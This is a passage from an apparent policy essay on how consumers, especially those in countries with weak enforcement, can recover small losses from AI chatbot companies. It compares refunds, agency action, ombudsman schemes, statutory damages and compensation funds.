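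A company that refunds wrongful charges only on request keeps some of the money. Suppose it wrongly charges a million people $20 each. If 78% ask for a refund and 83% of those get one (an optimistic use of the British figures), the company returns about $13 million and keeps $7 million. It would have to pay each successful complainant about 1.5 times their loss to give up the whole gain. Without a further penalty, a billing error in the company's favour is mildly profitable, and the company has little financial reason to look for it.

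Some small losses may not be worth remedying. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) note that getting a dollar to the victim of a product accident through the courts costs, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. Moving $20 from a company to a customer creates no wealth, so on purely economic grounds a procedure that costs $100 is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $100 of future harm. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that liability is often unwarranted where market forces and regulation are strong, though it may be desirable where they are weak.

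This argument is fairly persuasive for the subscriber in Seoul. She can complain, cancel and move to another chatbot, and a full trial over her $20 would be a waste. The man in Lyon has no subscription to cancel, so the company loses no revenue from him if it ignores his complaint. Competition does little for him because he never chose the service. Companies also face no market penalty for losses that nobody notices. The expense of courts is a reason to provide cheaper remedies rather than none.

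### Agencies, enforcement and the spread of protections

Agencies seldom return money over subscription charges, but they have done so in some cases. The outcome depends largely on whether the local agency takes the case. Gelling (2025), in *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator*, reports that New Zealand's Commerce Commission chose not to investigate a complaint about the same Copilot practice that led the ACCC to take Microsoft to court. Microsoft could still treat New Zealanders as it treated Australians, but no New Zealand agency was pressing it to do so at that point.

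The difficulty of enforcing orders abroad matters less for small harms than it might seem. Hardly anyone who has lost $20 obtains an order, and a company with many subscribers in a country would be foolish to defy a court there over such a sum. Enforcement is a real obstacle when an agency seeks a large total from a company with nothing to lose in that country, as happened with Clearview AI.

People in countries with weak enforcement would benefit if companies offered everyone the terms they offer Europeans. Companies have mostly not done this with contracts. OpenAI, for example, offers its European dispute terms and its more generous refund rules only in particular countries. Drafting another version of a contract costs a company very little, so it can limit each concession to the country whose law requires it. Changes to the product itself are more likely to spread to other countries, because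 maintaining a separate chatbot for each country is expensive.

### Users in countries with few remedies

Suppose a chatbot company wrongly charges $20 to a student whose country has no small-claims court, no collective actions and no active consumer agency. If the company is OpenAI, her contract specifies Californian law and arbitration. Without her government's help, she can still ask the company for a refund, ask the app store if she subscribed through one, or seek to reverse the payment if she used an international credit card. If she paid a local reseller in cash, she may have to rely on the company's goodwill.

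If the average income in her country is $100 a month, her loss equals six days' average income, and it counts as small only because no lawyer could recover it at a profit.

If the chatbot falsely states that a person there committed a crime, he has even less recourse, because there is no payment to reverse. He can ask the company for a correction. He might also have a claim under his country's defamation law, but he would have to pay for the case and then try to enforce the judgment in the United States. For people like him, the sceptic's conclusion is nearly right.

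*Cross-border enforcement of consumer law* (Riefa, 2022), a report for a working group of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, explains why governments do not fill this gap. Consumers' legal rights have grown much faster than the powers and procedures for enforcing them. Many agencies have no legal basis for acting across borders. Others lack money or cannot share what they know because of confidentiality rules. No binding international treaty covers the subject.

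Consumers International's *Recommendations for Interoperable & Consumer-centric Redress* finds a similar gap between the protection set out in data laws and what people can obtain when someone misuses their data abroad. Most data processing takes place in richer countries, so victims elsewhere often depend on foreign companies and authorities. The federation, which has more than 200 member groups, wants regulators to treat people equally whatever their nationality. It also suggests financial incentives for low-income countries to implement international agreements.

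Equal treatment could be particularly valuable because the student would not need an effective regulator in her own country. If American refund schemes had to include everyone harmed by the same conduct, she could receive money from a case the FTC had already won. The company would pay the refunds, but American taxpayers would bear part of the cost of finding and paying people abroad, which makes it hard to win political support for such a rule.

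Riefa expects a treaty to take a long time and recommends smaller steps in the meantime, such as shared databases, cooperation agreements and enforcement software. Software that searches contracts for unfair terms could let an agency with a few staff examine every major chatbot's terms. The agency would still need the power to make a company change its terms.

### Proposals for reform

An agency could order automatic refunds, in which a company credits everyone it overcharged without waiting for complaints. The premise that agencies seldom return money would then no longer hold, and the cost of an individual claim would not matter because nobody would have to make one. A bill in the US Senate, S. 4557, listed in GovInfo's *Consumers*, would require phone, cable, satellite and internet companies to refund customers automatically when their services are not working. A similar rule for chatbots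 would be cheap. A 16-hour outage is about 2% of a month, or 44 cents of a $20 subscription, and OpenAI voluntarily paid Korean subscribers about three times that in 2025. The main expense is investigating and proving less obvious overcharges. Automatic refunds also work only for losses that appear in the company's records, so they would not help the man in Lyon.

If AI companies had to join an ombudsman scheme that was free for claimants and obey its decisions, pursuing a small loss would no longer cost people more than they could recover. The scheme could also help non-users if it had the power to order corrections. But deciding a complaint properly would almost certainly cost more than $20. If the company had to pay $100 for each case, it would usually avoid the fee by refunding customers, including some who didn't deserve it. A large provider could absorb these costs, while a start-up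 with a few hundred subscribers in the country might stop selling there. The government would also need a way to penalize foreign companies that refused to join.

The law could award fixed statutory damages, a set sum for each violation regardless of the actual loss. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, provides for $100 to $1,000 per violation. Gilles and Friedman describe this as an enormous incentive for lawyers, who were suing banks and mortgage lenders under the Act while the FTC did not get involved. A payment of $100 could make an individual small claim worthwhile, and a group case costing $3 million would need 200,000 clients instead of a million. Fixed damages could also punish mistakes too harshly. A company that overcharged a million people by $20 each would owe $100 million at the lowest rate and $1 billion at the highest. Lawmakers could cap the total, but a Californian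 court might still regard anything above a foreign claimant's actual loss as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

Consumers International proposes that companies pay into a common compensation fund, with a board drawn from different sectors deciding who receives money. Claimants would not have to enforce an award against a foreign company, because the money would already be in the fund. The fund could also reach people in countries that offer few remedies. If providers paid ten cents a year for each of a billion users, it would have $100 million, enough for five million payments of $20 before administrative costs. Charging every company the same rate would weaken deterrence, because careful companies would subsidise careless ones. Contributions would therefore have to rise with the number of successful claims against a company, as insurance premiums do. The fund would also need a way to detect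 false claims without spending more than $20 on each.

A single website for cross-border dispute resolution could let a subscriber in any country file a complaint in her own language, which would reduce the cost of pursuing it. A voluntary version achieves little because companies rarely agree to take part, as the EU's abandoned platform shows. A compulsory version would need a way to collect awards. Card networks and app stores could do this, because they already handle the payments and can withhold them from a company that loses. However, this would give a few private companies even more influence over consumer disputes. A small developer who lost unfairly might also find, like the subscriber in Seoul, that $20 was too little to be worth contesting.
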